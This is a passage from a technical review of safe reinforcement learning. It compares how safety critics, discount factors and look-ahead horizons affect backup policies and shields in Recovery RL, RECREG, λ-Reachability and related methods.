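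Four of the five methods compared with Recovery RL used the same kind of safety critic, with the same discount factor γ and threshold ε, but trained a single policy. The comparison therefore tests whether a separate backup policy helps, but not which cost that policy should minimise. It also somewhat favours Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and ε for their own method and reused those values for the others.

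The experiments tested two kinds of backup policy. One is a neural network that minimises the critic's estimate. The other is a planner that simulates 5 to 15 steps in a learned model and minimises the sum of the critic's estimates over those steps. The table gives the tuned values of γ and ε and the warning distance they imply. The warning distance is the largest number of steps ahead at which a violation that is sure to happen still triggers an accurate shield.

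| Task | γ and ε, network | Warning distance | γ and ε, planner | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 |
| Object extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 | 0.85, 0.25 | 8 |
| Maze from images | 0.65, 0.1 | 5 | 0.6, 0.05 | 5 |
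| Surgical robot | 0.55, 0.05 | 5 | not tested | |

The planner did much better than the network on the two object-extraction tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect it is less affected by errors in the critic. But it also looks further ahead and uses different values of γ or ε, so the result doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also counted how many violations happened while the backup policy was already in control. In the maze, the share was 83% with the network and 86% with the planner. For object extraction without the moving obstacle, it was 95% and 98%. In these cases the critic had detected the danger, but the backup policy failed to prevent the violation. They point out that violations caused by late warnings are also counted as failures of the backup policy. The warning distance in the maze was two steps, so late warnings are a plausible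 cause there, and a higher γ at the same threshold would have produced earlier ones.

### Why a high discount factor can make every state look risky

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ for the ratio of successes to violations. Their evidence that a high γ makes safe and unsafe states harder to distinguish comes from maps of the critic's estimates on the navigation tasks, made after pretraining on recorded data. The maps don't show how many violations each γ would cause.

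This blurring does not contradict the theory that favours γ near 1, because the theory is about the safest possible policy, while this critic predicts violations under the current policy, which may be less safe. If the current policy has a 5% chance of hitting something on every step, even in open space, the discounted probability of a violation from open space is 0.05γ/(1 − 0.95γ). From a state one step before a certain collision, it is γ.

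| γ | Open space | One step before a certain collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.99, any threshold below 0.83 would keep the agent from moving, even in open space. The high risk estimates are correct, because this policy will eventually hit something wherever it starts, but they are of little use for deciding when a backup policy has to step in. If the critic estimated the risk under a competent backup policy, as in RECREG, the risk in open space would be near zero at any γ. Accumulated estimation errors, which grow as γ approaches 1, could also blur the maps, and the maps alone don't show whether the blur comes from these errors or from the policy's eventual collisions.

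Goodall and Belardinelli ran Recovery RL as a baseline with γ = 0.99 and thresholds between 0.000025 and 0.005, while its designers used γ of at most 0.85 and thresholds of at least 0.05. With the higher γ and lower thresholds, the shield would intervene almost everywhere unless the current policy was already very safe. Any excessive caution in that baseline may therefore come partly from these settings.

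### RECREG on small problems

The tabular experiments in RECREG use ten runs per task. In one comparison, both RECREG and a probabilistic shield have access to the exact transition probabilities. In the table, safety is the fraction of episodes without a violation, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | Probabilistic shield return | Probabilistic shield safety |
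|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 ± 0.2 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | −26.0 ± 1.0 | 0.990 ± 0.005 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.933 ± 0.067 | 0.978 ± 0.011 |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 0.99 | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 19.0 ± 1.5 | 0.985 ± 0.006 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 ± 0.001 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.966 ± 0.006 | 0.993 ± 0.003 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. Its safety on Media Streaming was below the requirement, but by no more than the standard error. The probabilistic shield missed the stated requirement on Colour Bomb V2, but it would have met the requirement of 0.975 given in the paper's appendix.

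Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in return to the probabilistic shield's larger and more complicated action set. That is plausible, but the learning algorithms also differ: RECREG uses tabular Q-learning, and the probabilistic shield uses PPO with a neural network. The shield's initial risk limit, listed as 0.01, could also contribute. If that limit applied to every task, the shield had only a quarter of the permitted risk on Media Streaming and a fifth on Bridge Crossing. Its measured safety of 0.990 on Media Streaming fits this explanation.

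RECREG's results on Mini Pacman are more informative because they compare three ways of estimating risk for the same kind of backup policy. With exact probabilities, the agent collected nearly all the reward at a safety of 0.997. With probabilities estimated from data, safety was 0.984 but the return fell to 0.063. When the agent learned the risk directly, without a model, the return was 0.912 but safety fell to 0.894, so it failed in more than 10% of episodes when the limit was 1%. The theorem guarantees safety once the estimates have converged, but with 8,124 states they evidently had not converged by the end of training.

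In Media Streaming, a short look-ahead can miss most of the risk. The agent manages a buffer with 20 possible levels, which must not run empty during a 40-step episode. On each step, one packet leaves with probability 0.7, and one arrives with probability 0.9 if the agent chooses "fast" (cost 1) or 0.1 if it chooses "slow" (cost 0). The shield looks 5 steps ahead. Suppose four packets are left and the agent chooses "slow" once, after which the backup policy always chooses "fast". The probability that the buffer runs empty is 0.065% within 5 steps but about 1.2% within 40 steps. If the 4% risk budget is divided equally among the steps, each action may carry a risk of up to 0.1%, so the shield approves "slow" even though its risk over 40 steps is about 12 times the limit.

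RECREG assumes that the look-ahead is long enough to detect dangerous actions, which is not true in this task. Even so, the two versions that depend on the look-ahead had safety levels of 0.961 and 0.985, both above the required 0.96. The guarantee adds up the risks as though every approved action carried the maximum allowed risk. In practice many actions carry far less, which may have offset the risk that the look-ahead missed.

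The horizons ranged from 2 to 20 steps, depending on the task. Goodall and Belardinelli didn't test how the results change with the horizon or with the backup policy's discount factor. Their ablations cover the reuse of experience across automaton states and two kinds of extra reward for staying away from violations. Without the reuse of experience, the backup policy learned slowly and safety was low.

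### RECREG with a learned simulator

For image-based tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, which learns a simulator of the environment and trains policies inside it. The most relevant comparison is with their earlier method, approximate model-based shielding. Both methods use the same type of simulator and a threshold of 0.01, look 30 or 50 steps ahead, and simulate 512 paths per check. Each result is an average over five runs.

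| Task | Earlier shield: return | Earlier shield: violation rate | RECREG: return | RECREG: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, general rule | 2,350 ± 340 | 0.00042 | 3,140 ± 326 | 0.00044 |
| Seaquest, surface within 30 steps | 2,480 ± 483 | 0.00020 | 2,700 ± 364 | 0.00025 |
| PointGoal1 | 16.7 ± 2.6 | 0.0038 | 17.3 ± 0.6 | 0.0050 |
| PointGoal2 | 6.4 ± 1.0 | 0.0126 | 7.9 ± 2.1 | 0.0213 |
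| CarGoal1 | 7.3 ± 3.5 | 0.0055 | 7.6 ± 3.2 | 0.0037 |

The general Seaquest rule requires the submarine to avoid enemies, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. Both shields prevented most violations on the three Safety Gym tasks, where an agent without a safety mechanism had violation rates of 0.056, 0.188 and 0.084. The differences between the two shields were mostly small compared with the standard errors.

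This comparison may not directly test the backup policy's objective. The earlier shield uses a discounted cost and the theory behind RECREG uses eventual discounting, but the backup policy in the image-based version is described only as minimising cost, and the shared settings list a discount factor of 0.997. If both backup policies used that value, a failure 50 steps ahead kept 86% of its weight in both. Their objectives would then have been nearly the same, so we should expect similar results.

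### A random look-ahead for humanoid robots

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, address the slow spread of information in one-step bootstrapping. They learn the worst danger signal that a robot will encounter under a fixed policy. A positive signal means that the robot is unsafe. The discounted equation from Fisac and colleagues learns a similar quantity, but each update uses only the next state. The new method computes each target in three steps:

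1. Draw a random number of steps n. After each step the look-ahead continues with probability λ, so the average length is 1/(1−λ).
2. Take the highest danger signal recorded over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, also look at the network's current estimate for the state that follows, and keep whichever is higher. Otherwise, ignore that estimate.

Because the target sometimes leaves out the network's estimate, errors shrink from one update to the next. If every value is updated exactly, the largest error falls to at most δ(1−λ)/(1−λδ) times its previous size. This factor is about 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes 7 sweeps instead of 459, although each sweep needs much longer stretches of recorded data.

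The method also gives late failures more weight. Suppose the signal is −1 until a certain failure N steps ahead, when it becomes +1. The learned value is 2w − 1, where w is the weight of the failure. Solving the equation for λ = δ gives

w = λᴺ × (1 + N(1−λ)),

compared with γᴺ for the one-step equation. At 0.99, a failure 60 steps ahead has a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.55. The value correctly signals danger up to 166 steps before the failure, compared with 68 for the one-step equation. Late failures still lose weight, but Chen and colleagues prove that the loss disappears as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays below 1.

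The experiments tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walking on flat ground, walking on rough ground and avoiding thrown balls. The baseline was the one-step equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. A supervised network, trained on the worst signal in each complete recording, shows what is possible with full information. For each critic, the table gives the percentage of states leading to a violation that were classed as safe.

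| Method | Average look-ahead | Flat, simulated | Rough, simulated | Balls, simulated | Flat, real robot | Balls, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| λ = 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 2 steps | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| λ = 0 | 1 step | 47.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 54.0% |
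| One-step baseline | 1 step | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |
| Supervised | whole recording | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |

The first four rows change only λ. When λ = 0, the target is the one-step equation with γ = δ, not γ = 1 as Chen and colleagues describe it. This explains why the simulated results for λ = 0 are so close to the baseline's.

A higher λ both changes the solution and speeds up learning, and training lasted only 2,000 updates, so these rows don't show how much each effect contributes. A second ablation, with λ fixed at 0.99, helps separate them. Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 and then 0.5 increased missed dangers on flat ground from 0.2% to 7.8% and then 17.5%. The recorded look-ahead was the same in all three cases, but a lower δ discards more of what lies beyond it. In the example above, this reduces the distance at which the value correctly signals danger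 from 166 steps to 78 and then 69. The solution therefore seems to matter, not just the speed of learning. Limiting the look-ahead to 50 steps instead of 200 had little effect. Missed dangers stayed at about 0.2% on flat ground and rose from 6.2% to 7.5% with thrown balls.

On the real robot, the longest look-ahead worked best for thrown balls, but λ = 0.5 missed slightly fewer dangers for balance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because motion capture made the balls' paths smooth and predictable, while the robot's own sensors were noisy. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time before a failure. They evaluate fixed walking policies and don't train a backup policy, so the experiments compare how well critics predict danger but don't test which objective leads to the safest actions.

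### Changing the horizon of a safety critic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* varies the horizon H. Its critic learns from recorded runs of a simulated four-legged robot. Each state is labeled safe if the run continues for the next H steps and unsafe otherwise. Because the labels come from recorded outcomes rather than bootstrapped estimates, they match a finite-horizon objective, unlike the targets of ordinary Q-learning.

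However, training gives later failures less weight, so the critic's output isn't a plain probability of failure within H steps. Suppose half the runs from some state fail after exactly 20 steps and the rest stay safe. If the weight falls by 5% per step, a classifier trained on these labels alone would estimate the risk at 26% instead of 50%. The training procedure also uses a fixed mix of safe and unsafe examples, which can raise or lower the estimates.

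The system's shield makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies a condition on the critic's value, without using a backup policy. Under random action noise, external disturbances and uneven ground, the system achieved substantially higher success rates than PPO trained under varied conditions or PPO with a different learned safety layer. These comparisons change several components at once, so the ablation on H gives more specific evidence about the horizon's effect. Longer horizons prevented more of the failures that develop over several steps, but they were harder to train and could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

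This agrees with the balance results on the real humanoid and with the noisy maze of De Asis and colleagues, where a moderate horizon worked best. The proofs favour long horizons because they compare exact solutions, but a learned critic has to predict the distant future from limited data, and beyond some point the prediction error outweighs the benefit of a longer horizon.

### The missing comparison

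None of these studies compares the number of failures among backup policies trained with finite-horizon, discounted and undiscounted objectives while keeping everything else equal. Pardo and colleagues isolate the effect of how time is treated, but they study rewards, and Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of the look-ahead using policies that don't change. The argument that discounting can make a backup policy choose the wrong action therefore still rests on proofs and calculations.

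The low discount factors in Recovery RL are consistent with that argument, because in its navigation tasks the agent can usually turn away from an obstacle shortly before hitting it. A critic that accounts for only the next few steps therefore still captures most of the relevant risk. The robot on the closed road, by contrast, has to decide 60 steps before the fall, so its critic has to account for many more steps.

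A direct test would need a task with a similar delay. The three backup policies would share the same network, training data and shield, and differ only in their training target. The tests would have to run far beyond the training horizon, because a policy that merely postpones failure looks safe until the failure occurs. If the calculations are right, the discounted policy should choose the delayed failure whenever γ⁶⁰ is smaller than the immediate risk of swerving, and the finite-horizon policy should do so whenever H is 60 or less. The undiscounted policy should avoid it in both cases, provided its critic learns accurate values without the stabilising effect of a discount.
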